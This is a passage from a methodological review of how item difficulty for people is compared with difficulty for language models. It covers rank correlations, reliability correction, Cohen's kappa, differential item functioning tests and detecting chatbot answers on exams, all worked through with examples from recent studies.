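Many studies avoid the ceiling by asking a model how hard an item would be for people. These ratings only weakly predict which items the model itself gets wrong. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* also checks whether models give higher difficulty ratings to the items they fail. Given one item a model failed and one it solved, the failed item has the higher rating 56 percent of the time on average, where chance is 50 percent. GPT-5 had the highest figure, 67 percent.

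For the ratings, the models saw each item with its correct answer. The table gives the rank correlation between human difficulty and each of the two kinds of machine difficulty.

| Test | Ratings, average model | Ratings, best model | Models' own failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Cambridge reading and verbal SAT | 0.29–0.30 | 0.49–0.50 | 0.30–0.31 |
| SAT math | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.39 |

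The models' failures match human difficulty less well than the best models' ratings do, but about as well as the average model's ratings. This only partly supports the study's conclusion that the failures match even less well than the ratings. The comparison is also uneven, because the failures combine all 21 models and each rating comes from one model.

The models' ratings agreed more with one another than with the students' results, a pattern the study calls a machine consensus. Averaging the ratings can't correct errors about difficulty that the models share. Combining the best raters raised the correlation on SAT math from 0.56 to 0.66, but the correlation fell once the pool grew beyond 14 models. On the medical exam, adding models to the best one lowered the correlation from the start.

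Stronger models tend to rate items as too easy. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, GPT-4.1 labeled 43 percent of the hard reading and writing items as hard, GPT-5.4 labeled 5 percent, and GPT-5 labeled none. GPT-5 called most items easy, but its labels still partly followed the real order of difficulty, with a rank correlation of 0.46. Its agreement with the real levels was higher with minimal reasoning (0.41) than at the default setting (0.20). In a separate test on a larger set of items, asking it to respond as a weak student raised agreement from 0.14 to 0.43. A persona can evidently change a model's ratings much more than its answers.

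How researchers ask for ratings also matters. Kolesnikova and colleagues had three models either estimate the share of children who would solve a task or say which of two tasks was harder. Without examples, the estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.49 with real difficulty, and the comparisons 0.73. Each model's average correlation across all the methods was between 0.63 and 0.67. Xiong and colleagues also found that comparisons worked better than single ratings, but their best correlations with the difficulty of medical items were only 0.42 and 0.44. Acquaye and colleagues got correlations near zero when they asked models for the percentage of students who would solve each item. GPT-4o was among the models in both math studies, so a poor result may reflect how the model was asked or which items were used rather than a general inability to judge difficulty.

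A good overall correlation can also hide large errors on particular items. In one comparison, 770 Indonesian undergraduates took a test of 32 basic arithmetic items, and four AI systems, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ChatGPT 5.2, rated each item's difficulty five times on a scale from 1 to 100. The ratings had rank correlations of 0.52 to 0.70 with the students' IRT difficulties, but the systems badly underestimated the difficulty of some fraction items. Only 34 percent of the students solved 100 ÷ ½, yet no system rated it above 18 in any run, so repeating the ratings would not have revealed the error. Common wrong answers were 50 and 100, which the researchers attribute to a belief that division makes numbers smaller. They suspect the systems rated the item by how early schools teach it rather than by how often people misunderstand it.

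## Measuring how closely two profiles agree

He-Yueya and colleagues introduced the standard measure of agreement between human and machine difficulty profiles, which they called *psychometric alignment*. After people and machines answer the same items, the researcher fits one Rasch model to the human answers and another to the machine answers to estimate each item's difficulty for each group. Psychometric alignment is the correlation between the two sets of estimates.

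He-Yueya and colleagues first tried the measure on simulated students, for whom they knew the true difficulty of each item. Two groups of 200 students answered 50 items, and each simulation was repeated 20 times. When every item was equally hard for both groups, the average correlation was 0.95, and it hardly changed when one group was weaker. They then made some items differ in difficulty between the groups. The correlation fell to 0.87 with five such items, 0.81 with ten, and 0.37 with all 50.

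The measure is sensitive to disagreement and unaffected by differences in overall ability, as it should be. But two profiles can correlate highly even when some items differ in difficulty between the groups. At a correlation of 0.81, a fifth of the items differed in difficulty between the two groups, and at 0.37 all of them did.

### What a correlation leaves out

He-Yueya and colleagues used Pearson's correlation, which depends on the size of the gaps between difficulties. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* used Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the items. The choice matters when a few items are extreme. Suppose six items have difficulties of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 and 4 logits for people, and 0.5, −1, 1, 0, −0.5 and 4 for a model. Pearson's correlation is 0.81 and Spearman's is 0.31. Without the last item, both are −0.2. All of the apparent agreement comes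 from one item that is very hard for both people and the model. A researcher would see this by plotting the two lists against each other.

Neither coefficient reflects a difference in overall difficulty. Both would still be 1 if every item were two logits harder for a machine than for people, or if the gaps between items were half as large for the machine. Geirhos and colleagues left correlation out of their comparison of errors because it does not measure agreement. Ignoring a difference in overall difficulty is reasonable for a claim about which items are relatively hard, but a simulation of students should get overall difficulty right too. Alongside the correlations, Zhou and colleagues therefore report the average difference between simulated and human difficulty and the root-mean-square error, which reflects the typical size of the differences. An average difference in logits is meaningful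 only if both groups' difficulties are on the same scale, because separate Rasch fits each have their own zero.

*Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) suggests a way to check the level of difficulty for a single language model. An IRT model of the human answers predicts how likely an average test-taker is to solve each item, and the researcher compares these predictions with the probabilities the language model gives to the correct answers.

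### The random floor and the human ceiling

Whether a correlation of 0.58 is high depends on the correlation that guessing would produce and on how closely two groups of people agree. The *random floor* is the correlation between the human profile and a profile from random answers. The *human ceiling* is the correlation between the profiles of two samples from the same human population.

He-Yueya and colleagues measured both on three tests of 50 items each. The first used multiple-choice math questions from Eedi, an online platform whose users in the study were mostly 11 or 12 years old. The second used parents' reports of which words their toddlers could say, and the third used the answers of English speakers learning Spanish on Duolingo. To estimate the ceiling, they compared one sample of people with 20 others of the same size. Each sample had 150 people for the first two tests and 500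 for Duolingo.

| Test | Random floor | Best model with personas | Human ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| Toddlers' words | −0.09 | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| Spanish vocabulary | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.74 |

The ceiling is lowest for Spanish, even though that test had the largest samples. More than 87 percent of the answers were correct, which leaves few errors for estimating difficulty. A model that reached 0.74 on the Spanish test would agree with the learners about as well as another group of learners does, but 0.74 on the math test would be well below that test's ceiling.

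A chance baseline estimated from one set of random answers is uncertain. With 50 items, correlations between unrelated lists have a standard deviation of about 0.14, so a correlation between −0.28 and 0.28 could easily arise by chance. A researcher should generate many random sets, or shuffle the item labels many times, and report the range of correlations.

He-Yueya and colleagues tried two ways of producing a varied group of machine respondents. They first had ten open models answer the math questions 15 times each, with different amounts of randomness, for 150 sets of answers in total. The combined profile did not align strongly with the students' profile. The 150 sets came from only ten models, so they varied much less than answers from 150 students would.

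Giving five models personas based on real students, including their age, gender and whether they qualified for free school meals, worked better. On math, the small model Llama-8b and the larger GPT-3.5 both reached 0.58, while GPT-4 reached only 0.20, which is within the range of chance. Llama-8b matched or beat both GPT models on all three tests, and the researchers conclude that smaller models often align better. One exception was the test of toddlers' words, where Llama-70b had the best result, with 0.61 against 0.40 for Llama-8b.

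The best math prompt told the model to judge whether the student described could solve the question and, if the student would probably struggle, to give a plausible wrong answer. The 0.58 therefore partly reflects the model's estimate of what an 11-year-old finds hard.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are a poor guide to current systems. The newer studies from the previous section still use this measure, and their correlations ranged from 0.13 to 0.90. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* estimated machine difficulty from far larger samples of 4,354 to 5,870 language models per test. It had no human answers, so it used stand-ins for human difficulty, such as school grade and answer length. The highest correlation was 0.56, for answer length on a set of competition math problems. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation for answer length was −0.28, so it is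 not a dependable stand-in.

### Correcting for noise

Chance errors in either profile pull a correlation toward zero. Two solvers with identical true difficulties would still correlate below 1 if each had answered only a few times. Psychologists correct for this with the *reliability* of each profile, which is the correlation expected between two independent measurements of it:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(human reliability × machine reliability)

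The human ceiling is an estimate of the human reliability. For the math test, the observed correlation was 0.58 and the human ceiling was 0.93. If we assume a machine reliability of 0.80, the corrected correlation is 0.58 / √(0.93 × 0.80), or 0.67. Under that assumption, noise explains less than half of the gap between the observed correlation and perfect agreement.

If the assumed machine reliability were 0.40, the same result would become 0.95, and an unreliable model would look almost human. Researchers should therefore measure machine reliability. They can split a model's runs into two halves and correlate the profiles from each half. If that correlation is r, the reliability of the full set is about 2r / (1 + r), so halves that correlate at 0.67 imply a reliability of 0.80. This gives the reliability of one model's profile, but for a claim about language models in general, each half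 should contain different models.

The formula also shows that a machine can exceed the human ceiling. A machine with no noise and the same true difficulties as people would correlate with one human sample at √0.93, or about 0.96, because only one side of the comparison would contain chance errors.

Human noise can be much larger. The percentages that Le and colleagues give in their study of deliberately obscured programs fit 600 answers from the 50 students. Each of the 20 programs came in five versions, so each version got about six answers, and a success rate from six answers is typically off by nearly 20 percentage points. If the true success rates had a standard deviation of 20 points, the success rates from two such samples of students would correlate at only about 0.55. Correcting for human noise alone would then raise the correlation for one of the reasoning models from 0.37 to 0.50.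 The correlations near zero would remain near zero, so noise in the human data cannot explain why the two kinds of model differ.

The correction does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from having few items. A correlation of 0.58 across 50 items has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.36 to 0.74, and only more items can narrow it.

### Counting shared errors

A difficulty profile requires many answers to each item. If each solver has answered only once, a researcher can instead count how often a person and a model are both right or both wrong. Geirhos and colleagues call this *error consistency* and measure it with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

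kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a person gets 90 of 100 items right and a model gets 80 right. If their errors are unrelated, we expect both to be right on 72 items (0.9 × 0.8) and both wrong on two (0.1 × 0.2). Chance agreement is therefore 0.74. If they agree on 80 items, kappa is (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or 0.23.

This result is based on very few items. The person and the model share five errors, and we would expect two by chance. Five or more shared errors would happen by chance about one time in 40.

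Kappa is 0 when two solvers agree as often as chance predicts and 1 when they agree on every item. But two solvers with different accuracies cannot reach 1. If a person answers 90 of 100 items correctly and a model answers 80, the model must miss at least ten items that the person gets right. Even if it also missed every item the person missed, they would agree on only 90 items, and kappa would be 0.62. So a low kappa can partly reflect a gap in accuracy, even though the formula corrects for chance agreement.

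*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) reanalyzed a well-known comparison of people with image classifiers, calculating confidence intervals by resampling the data. The intervals for different models overlapped, so the data did not show which model was closest to people. People still agreed more with one another than with the models.

*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) shows that when a researcher compares one model with a group of people, kappa equals twice the covariance between the model's results and the share of people who solve each item (the group's difficulty profile), divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance. Covariance is the part of a correlation that measures how two lists vary together. Kappa is higher when the model solves the items that most people solve and fails the ones that most people miss.

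Kappa also needs a human ceiling. In the same paper, ten people judged images that tested how they group shapes. The average kappa between two people was 0.49, but single pairs ranged from 0.15 to 0.81, so a ceiling based on one pair would be very unreliable. The model's score and the ceiling also have to be measured against the same kind of target, either individuals or a group average, because a group average is less noisy than one person's answers and may be easier for a model to match.

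*HumanVQA* (2026), a test of questions about images, compares each person with the rest of the group. When people could take their time, kappa was 0.63 in one condition and 0.51 in another. The best models reached about 0.4, well below both. But when people saw the images only briefly, their agreement with the group fell to 0.37 and 0.39, so a kappa of 0.4 would be as high as human agreement under those conditions. *LAION-C* (2025), a test of image recognition, reports values between 0.15 and 0.45 and calls the differences between people and models "still quite large" relative to a theoretical maximum of 1, but the level of agreement among people would be a fairer standard.

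### Why published correlations differ so much

In recent studies, correlations between human and machine difficulty range from clearly negative to moderately positive. Much of this variation may come from differences in what each study correlated.

In *RIDE*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 2,000 advanced math questions to 35 language models and compared the results with ratings of how hard each question should be for people. In *HUME*, El Assadi, Chung and colleagues (2025) compared people's scores with language models' scores on whole tasks, such as judging the sentiment of Arabic texts. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote questions that should be easy for people and compared accuracy by subcategory, such as counting objects or logical deduction.

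| Study | One data point | Data points | Correlation of difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues, reasoning models | Version of a program | 100 | 0.30 to 0.47 |
| Le and colleagues, other models | Version of a program | 100 | 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Li and colleagues, by question | Math question | 2,000 | 0.34 |
| Li and colleagues, by level | Rated level of difficulty | Apparently 10 | 0.52 |
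| El Assadi and colleagues | Task in one language | 19 | 0.52 |
| Kelly and colleagues | Subcategory of questions | 19 | −0.64 |

Li and colleagues calculated both figures from the same answers. Across single questions, rated difficulty had a correlation of 0.34 with the models' error rate. When they averaged the models' accuracy within each rated level, the correlation rose to 0.52 (reported as −0.52 because accuracy falls as difficulty rises). Averaging removes the differences between questions at the same level, which the ratings can't predict. But the higher figure is weaker evidence of a relationship, because averaging leaves only ten data points. With so few, a correlation at least that far from zero would turn up by chance about one time in eight, while 0.34 across 2,000 questions is almost certainly not chance.

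**Averaging over categories** can even reverse the sign. Suppose people and a model answer three vision items and three math items.

| Item | Humans | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Vision 1 | 95% | 70% |
| Vision 2 | 85% | 60% |
| Vision 3 | 75% | 50% |
| Math 1 | 80% | 100% |
| Math 2 | 70% | 90% |
| Math 3 | 60% | 80% |

Within each category, the items that are harder for people are also harder for the model, and the correlation is 1. Across all six items, the correlation is −0.24. Between the two category averages it is −1, because people do better on vision and the model does better on math. Someone deciding which kinds of work to give a model needs the comparison between categories. The correlation within math is more informative about whether people and the model solve math problems in the same way.

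Mixing categories can also create a positive correlation. In the program-reading study, both the students and the strongest model did better in Python than in JavaScript. This shared difference could produce part of the correlation even if, within each language, the programs that were harder for the students were not the ones that were harder for the model. Calculating the correlation separately for each language would test this.

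Comparing difficulty across whole tasks brings further problems. El Assadi and colleagues interpret their correlation as a sign that people and models find some of the same tasks difficult. However, the tasks use different scoring measures, and some of the agreement may arise because some measures give higher scores than others. Some tasks also have doubtful answer keys. In one task, annotators labeling the emotion in short texts often disagreed with one another and matched the key only 46 percent of the time. People and models can both score badly on such a task because its key is poor. With 19 tasks, the confidence interval for the correlation is also wide, from roughly 0.1 to 0.8.

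Collecting more machine results for the same few items does not solve this problem. Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, combined 890 results from studies in which language models graded children's short written answers. The study measured human difficulty by how much human graders disagreed, and found no association with how well the models did. But the results covered only ten items, and the estimated effect of zero had a 95 percent interval from −0.27 to 0.28, which leaves room for a modest relation in either direction.

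**The choice of items** may explain much of the negative correlation in *Humanity's First Exam*. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries. Models are good at logical deduction, so a writer may need an unusually tricky question to make one fail, and such a question is likely to be hard for people too. Models are worse at counting objects in pictures, so an ordinary question can make one fail. People would then score lower in the categories where models are strong, even if people and models would agree on which questions are hard in a random sample. The differences in people's scores were also small. People answered 76 percent of math and algorithmic questions correctly and 84 percent of vision questions, while the models got 98 and 83 percent.

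People's accuracy covers all 315 candidate questions, while the models' covers only the 136 that remained after the researchers removed flawed questions and those that fewer than three of four people had solved. This difference is probably not the main cause of the reversal, because the five models from the writing stage showed the same order of broad categories on all 315.

Removing the hard questions illustrates **restricted range**, where the remaining items differ too little in difficulty for a correlation to appear. Among the 136 final questions, models got 89 percent right on those that all four people had solved and 93 percent on those that three had solved. Kelly and colleagues conclude that human agreement does not predict model accuracy there. But the two groups of questions may be equally hard for people. If every question had an 87 percent chance of being solved by any one person,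 all four people would have solved about 63 percent of the questions that passed the filter, which matches the actual share. The split between the two groups could therefore be due to chance, in which case it could not predict model accuracy.

A standard formula gives the size of the effect when a researcher selects items by their human difficulty. If r is the correlation across all items and u is the standard deviation of human difficulty among the selected items divided by that among all items, the expected correlation is:

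r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Halving the spread of item difficulties reduces a correlation of 0.60 to 0.35. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) gives a real example, although it compares models' performance with their confidence rather than with human performance. The correlation across a set of reading questions fell from 0.59 to 0.23 when the researchers kept only the 1,015 items on which both the success rate and the confidence rate across models were between 10 and 90 percent.

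Adding a few trivial items and a few nearly impossible ones can raise the correlation between two profiles even if they agree no more closely on the items in between. The human ceiling also changes with the range of difficulty, so researchers should recalculate it whenever they add or remove items.

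## Finding single items that behave differently

Psychometricians find items that behave differently between groups by testing for *differential item functioning* (DIF). The correlation between two difficulty profiles doesn't identify these items. An item has DIF if solvers of equal overall ability have different chances of solving it depending on their group. Psychometricians usually compare groups of people, such as girls and boys, because an item with DIF may make a test unfair. Researchers have recently begun to use the same methods to compare people with machines.

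Differential item functioning (DIF) is the difference between groups on an item that remains after taking ability into account. Wyman and Zhang (2026), in *Consensus Among Differential Item Functioning Effect Size Measures*, call a gap in average scores *impact* when it reflects a real difference in ability between the groups. A machine can solve an item more often than people do overall, yet the item can still show DIF against the machine if people with equally high scores solve it even more often.

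### The Mantel-Haenszel method

The statisticians Mantel and Haenszel published this method in 1959 for studies of disease. To apply it to a test, the researcher first divides all solvers into bands by their scores. Within each band, she counts how many people and how many machines got the item right or wrong. Here are invented counts for one item, with two bands:

| Score band | Humans right | Humans wrong | Machines right | Machines wrong |
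|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 | 60 | 3 | 7 |
| High | 80 | 20 | 12 | 8 |

People solve the item 60 percent of the time overall, and machines solve it 50 percent of the time. But two-thirds of the machines are high scorers, compared with half of the people. People with the same mix of scores as the machines would solve it 67 percent of the time, so the gap after adjusting for scores is about 17 percentage points rather than 10.

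The researcher then combines the bands into a *common odds ratio*, which compares the odds that a person solves the item with the odds that a machine with a similar score does:

common odds ratio = sum of (humans right × machines wrong / band total) / sum of (humans wrong × machines right / band total)

For this item, the numerator is 40 × 7 / 110 + 80 × 8 / 120, or 7.88. The denominator is 60 × 3 / 110 + 20 × 12 / 120, or 3.64. The ratio is 2.17, so a person's odds of solving the item are about twice those of a machine with a similar score. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and a ratio below 1 would mean the machines had better odds.

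Testing companies usually multiply the natural logarithm of this ratio by −2.35, which gives −1.82 here. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, describe the standard way to classify the result by its absolute value. DIF is negligible if the value is below 1 or not significantly different from zero, large if it is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1, and intermediate otherwise. The limits of 1 and 1.5 correspond to odds ratios of about 1.5 and 1.9.

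By size alone, 2.17 is a large disadvantage for the machines. But the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.93 to 5.0, so the difference is not statistically significant and the item would officially count as negligible. Twice as many answers in the same proportions would make the difference significant, and more than four times as many would put the item in the large class. If the 30 machine answers were repeated runs of a few models, they would be even weaker evidence, because such runs are not independent.

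### Logistic regression

Using a common odds ratio means assuming that one group has about the same advantage at every score, which psychometricians call *uniform* DIF. In *non-uniform* DIF, the advantage changes with ability. Suppose machines solve an item 60 percent of the time in both the low and high score bands, while people solve it 40 percent of the time in the low band and 80 percent in the high band. With 100 people and 100 machines in each band, the common odds ratio is exactly 1. The machines' advantage in the low band cancels out their disadvantage in the high band, so the Mantel-Haenszel method does not detect either difference.

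Logistic regression can detect both kinds of DIF. It predicts the log-odds of success on the item, in logits:

log-odds = b0 + b1 × score + b2 × group + b3 × score × group

The group variable is 0 for a person and 1 for a machine. The researcher fits the model three times, first with the score alone, then with the group added, and finally with the product of score and group added as well. If adding the group improves the fit significantly, the item shows uniform DIF. If adding the product improves it further, the DIF is non-uniform.

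If the score is coded 0 for the low band and 1 for the high band, the item in the table has b2 = −0.44 and b3 = −0.54. The machines' disadvantage is therefore 0.44 logits among low scorers and 0.98 among high scorers. With so few machine answers, that increase could easily be due to chance.

The usual measure of size is the gain in *pseudo-R²*, which reflects how much better a model predicts the answers than one that gives every solver the same chance. Adding the group and the product raises it by 0.012, from 0.110 to 0.122. One common threshold for meaningful DIF is 0.035, so regression would not flag this item even though its odds ratio looks large. Part of the reason is that the machines gave only 30 of the 230 answers, and predicting a small group poorly has little effect on the overall fit. With ten times as many machine answers in the same proportions, the gain would be 0.021.

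Thresholds vary between studies too. *Extending the PROMIS item bank*, which examines a health questionnaire, uses a gain of 0.02 as its threshold. *Item Response Theory Analysis of the Dark Factor of Personality Scale* follows a guideline that treats any effect below 0.13 as negligible. Wyman and Zhang compared 15 effect size measures on simulated data and recommend reporting three together: the Mantel-Haenszel value, the pseudo-R² and a measure that shows which group the item favors. A significance test alone is not enough, because even a trivial difference becomes significant in a large enough sample.

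### Students and six chatbots

*Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to two multiple-choice tests. One was a 22-item chemistry test taken by 931 high school students, and the other was the 40-item quantitative section of a university entrance exam, taken by more than 4,800 people. The chatbots were an older and a newer model from each of three companies: GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and 3 Pro, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 4.5. Each chatbot received the test as a PDF file and answered it 20 times, for 120 answer sheets in total.

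The researchers matched solvers on their *rest score*, the number of correct answers on all the other items, and removed people whose scores fell outside the chatbots' range. Using the Mantel-Haenszel method, they flagged an item if the difference between the groups was significant and one group's odds of answering correctly were at least 1.5 times the other's. Using regression, they flagged an item if the difference was significant and pseudo-R² rose by at least 0.035.

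The Mantel-Haenszel method flagged 46 of the 62 items and regression flagged 20. All 20 were on both lists, but in every case the two methods disagreed about which group the item favored. These four chemistry items illustrate the pattern:

| Item | Students correct | Chatbots correct | Favored group, Mantel-Haenszel | Favored group, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 92% | 48% | Chatbots | Students |
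| 15 | 78% | 37% | Chatbots | Students |
| 16 | 43% | 92% | Students | Chatbots |
| 17 | 48% | 98% | Students | Chatbots |

The raw scores agree with the regression list on all ten of its chemistry items and contradict the Mantel-Haenszel list on all 17 of its chemistry items. Matching on ability can reverse a raw gap, but it is hard to see how it could do so here, because the chatbots averaged 76 percent on the test and the students 71 percent. For item 6 to favor the chatbots, students with similar scores would have to solve it less than about half the time, yet 92 percent of all students solved it.

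The simplest explanation for the disagreement is a reversed sign in the Mantel-Haenszel analysis, which could happen if the software treated the chatbots as the baseline group. Nobody has confirmed this, and doing so would require rerunning the analysis. Zeinfeld and colleagues instead treat the disagreement as a reason to look for false alarms. They also cite items 6 and 7 as cases where DIF reveals a chatbot advantage that the raw averages hide, but that interpretation is wrong if the sign is reversed.

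Zeinfeld and colleagues measured false alarms with **placebo tests**. They replaced the chatbots with 60 randomly chosen people, repeated both analyses and counted the flagged items, 50 times for each test. Any flag here is a mistake, since both groups come from the same population. The researchers conclude that the Mantel-Haenszel method is too noisy to use alone and that regression is far more stable.

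Their counts support this only for the entrance exam, where the Mantel-Haenszel method produced false alarms in 3.4 percent of item tests and regression produced none. On the chemistry test, the rates were 2.5 percent for Mantel-Haenszel and about 3 percent for regression. All these rates are below the 5 percent that a conventional significance test allows, so the kind of random error that these placebo tests measure can't explain most of the long Mantel-Haenszel list.

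The placebo groups also differed from the chatbots in that they contained 60 different people, while the chatbot answers were repeated runs of six models. A placebo group of 20 copies each of six students' answer sheets would be a better test of the chatbot comparison, and it would probably produce more false alarms.

Regression's mistakes on the chemistry test came mostly from items 5, 9 and 10, each of which it flagged in 8 to 11 of the 50 runs. Students' success on each of these items had a correlation of only 0.04 to 0.11 with their scores on the rest of the test. Zeinfeld and colleagues therefore recommend using regression only on items where this correlation is at least 0.20. This filter makes sense, because matching people on a score is little help if the score barely predicts who will solve the item. But the researchers chose it after seeing which items had failed, so it needs testing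 on new data.

Two chemistry experts then read the items that regression had flagged, knowing which group each item favored. They concluded that chatbots did well on items that required formal rules and on items where students often hold a misconception, such as the idea that table salt consists of atoms rather than ions. Students did better on items with incomplete diagrams of particles, subtle wording or long calculations.

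This expert reading is useful for generating hypotheses but is weak evidence for them. The experts explained the students' advantage on item 14 partly by its many steps, yet item 16, which favored the chatbots, also involves a series of steps. The experts did not read any unflagged items, so nobody knows how many of those also have diagrams or subtle wording. Zeinfeld and colleagues acknowledge this gap. The chatbots may also have failed the diagram items because of how they processed images in a PDF rather than how they reasoned about chemistry.

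Another problem is that the chatbots' scores formed two clusters, with older models scoring lower than newer ones. If the chatbots' advantage appears to change with ability in a regression, that may actually reflect differences between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2.

### DIF depends on the other items

Every DIF method has to match people and machines of equal ability, usually using only the test itself. Suppose a student and a chatbot both get 15 of 22 items right, but the student misses long calculations and the chatbot misses diagrams. Matching on total score treats them as equally able in chemistry. The diagram items will then show DIF against chatbots and the calculations will show DIF against students. This happens even though neither set of items is faulty, because the score combines two skills that the groups have in different proportions.

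Maeda and Lu suspect this explains much of the DIF in school tests. In their data, words such as "summarize" and "narrator" were common in items that favored girls. They suggest girls may write better than boys with the same total score, which would mean the boys do better on the other items. Only the writing items would stand out, because there are fewer of them.

Researchers who compare IRT difficulties face the same problem in another form. Each group's difficulty scale has its own zero, so researchers have to link the two scales through *anchor items*, which they assume are equally difficult for both groups. But the purpose of the analysis is to find out which items are equally difficult. Halpin (2022) discusses this circularity in *Differential Item Functioning via Robust Scaling*.

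A small example shows how much depends on the anchors. Five items are equally hard for people. For machines, items 4 and 5 are each two logits harder than items 1, 2 and 3. The table gives the extra difficulty for machines, in logits, under three choices of anchors:

| Items | Anchors are 1, 2 and 3 | Anchors are 4 and 5 | Average of all five set equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | −2 | −0.8 |
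| 4 and 5 | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |

The same answers can mean that machines have trouble with two items, that they are unusually good at the other three, or that all five items have DIF. Only the two-logit gap between the two sets is the same in every case. *A Different View on DIF* (Bechger, Maris and Verstralen, 2010) therefore describes DIF as a change in items relative to each other. Matching on a total score is closest to the last column because it assumes that advantages on some items cancel out disadvantages on others, as *A New Stopping Criterion for Rasch Trees* points out.

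A traditional remedy is to start with provisional anchors, test the remaining items, drop any anchors that show differential item functioning (DIF), and repeat. According to Halpin, this wrongly flags too many items when about a quarter or more of the items favor the same group. His method treats items with DIF as outliers from a common shift and needs no anchors chosen in advance. However, it is guaranteed to resist distortion only if fewer than half of the items have DIF, a limit that no estimator of its type can exceed.

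That assumption is reasonable for two groups of schoolchildren taking a carefully edited test, but much less safe when comparing people with machines. In the chemistry comparison, regression flagged 10 of the 22 items and the Mantel-Haenszel method flagged 17. A researcher should therefore repeat the analysis with several sets of anchors and report which items are flagged every time.

### Recognizing a chatbot by its answers

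A researcher can check whether one solver's answers as a whole fit the human difficulty profile, instead of testing each item. The simplest measure counts pairs of items in which the solver missed the easier one and solved the harder one. On a six-item test, a solver who gets only the three easiest items right has no such pairs, while one who gets only the three hardest right has nine, the most possible for that score.

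In *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses*, Strugatski and Alexandron (2024) used this count and three related measures to look for cheating. They mixed answers from ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with those of students on two tests. When 5 percent of the answer sheets came from one chatbot, its answers fitted the common pattern significantly worse than the students' did, for every chatbot, test and measure. The chatbots' answer patterns also differed from one another.

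When a quarter of the sheets came from a chatbot, most of the differences disappeared. The measures depend on which items are easy and hard in the whole sample, and the chatbot's answers had begun to change that. This can happen in any comparison that estimates difficulty from people and machines together. For this purpose, it is better to estimate difficulty from the human answers alone.

Sorenson and Hanson (2024), in *Identifying Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Use on Multiple-Choice, General Chemistry Exams*, applied a Rasch model to 20 college exams. ChatGPT's overall scores did not distinguish it from students, and its answers stood out clearly only after they set the ability scale using questions most students got right. Florida State University, where they did the research, reports that ChatGPT sometimes missed every easier question and solved every hard one.

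On most of the exams, a threshold that caught every ChatGPT answer sheet wrongly flagged fewer than 10 percent of the students. This is good evidence that ChatGPT's answer patterns differ from students', but it is a poor basis for accusing anyone. If ten students in a class of 200 used ChatGPT, a threshold that caught all ten with a false-alarm rate of 10 percent would also flag 19 students who had not used it. Strugatski and Alexandron add that people with learning disabilities can have unusual patterns too.

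### What DIF says about mechanism

Finding no DIF doesn't show that people and machines solve items the same way. The study may have been too small to detect a difference. The invented item above had an odds ratio of 2.17, yet the result was not statistically significant. Maeda and Lu write that DIF analysis needs at least hundreds of people per group for each item, and few studies have hundreds of independent machine respondents. To claim that an item has no DIF, a researcher should report a confidence interval narrow enough to rule out a difference that would matter. Even that would show only that the item is equally hard for both groups at equal scores. As with any match in difficulty, the two groups could still be solving the item differently.

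Finding DIF doesn't show that the mechanisms differ, either. *Performance differences with and without differential item functioning* distinguishes DIF, a statistical property of an item, from bias, which is a theory about the cause. The same distinction applies to claims about mechanism, because DIF shows that something about the item affects the groups differently but doesn't identify what.

Differential item functioning (DIF) is also common among people. Maeda and Lu analyzed 42,180 English and math items for American students in grades 3 to 11, comparing eight pairs of groups. The item writers had followed guidelines for avoiding bias, yet about 6 percent of the items showed at least intermediate DIF between girls and boys. Few people would conclude from this that girls and boys do arithmetic by different mechanisms. Between students still learning English and their classmates, the estimated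 share was about 25 percent, although chance errors inflate that figure.

DIF can appear even when the solvers are the same. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave 102 language models, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters, the same 250 math problems in 11 languages. On average, 48 percent of the tested items showed significant DIF relative to English, ranging from 34 to 63 percent across languages. The average shift was 1.14 logits. When 103 models answered a translated set of academic questions in seven languages, the average was 32 percent, but 69 percent for Swahili.

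These rates are somewhat high because Dhar and colleagues used the quarter of items whose difficulty rank changed least between languages as anchors and tested only the rest. If none of the anchors had DIF, the share for all 250 math problems would be about 36 percent. Some of the DIF may also come from translations that changed the problem. A model could also work differently in Swahili and English, but a simpler possibility is that it does the arithmetic in the same way and sometimes misunderstands the question. Misunderstood questions could also produce DIF in a comparison between people and chatbots.

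Researchers should therefore use DIF between groups of people as a baseline. They can run the same analysis, with the same thresholds and group sizes, on two random samples and then on groups that differ in some real way, such as school, first language or training. Comparing random samples shows how many flagged items to expect by chance, as in the placebo tests by Zeinfeld and colleagues. Comparing real groups also shows how much item difficulty varies between people who presumably reason in broadly similar ways.

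The choice of human groups can change the conclusion. The invented item had a Mantel-Haenszel value of −1.82. The items that Maeda and Lu studied had an average value of 0 between girls and boys, with a standard deviation of 0.52, so −1.82 would be extremely unusual for that comparison. Between English learners and their classmates, the average was −0.30 and the standard deviation was 0.89. If those values follow a normal curve, about 4 percent of the items put English learners at a disadvantage at least as large as the machines' disadvantage on the invented item.

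## Separating the solver from the features of the items

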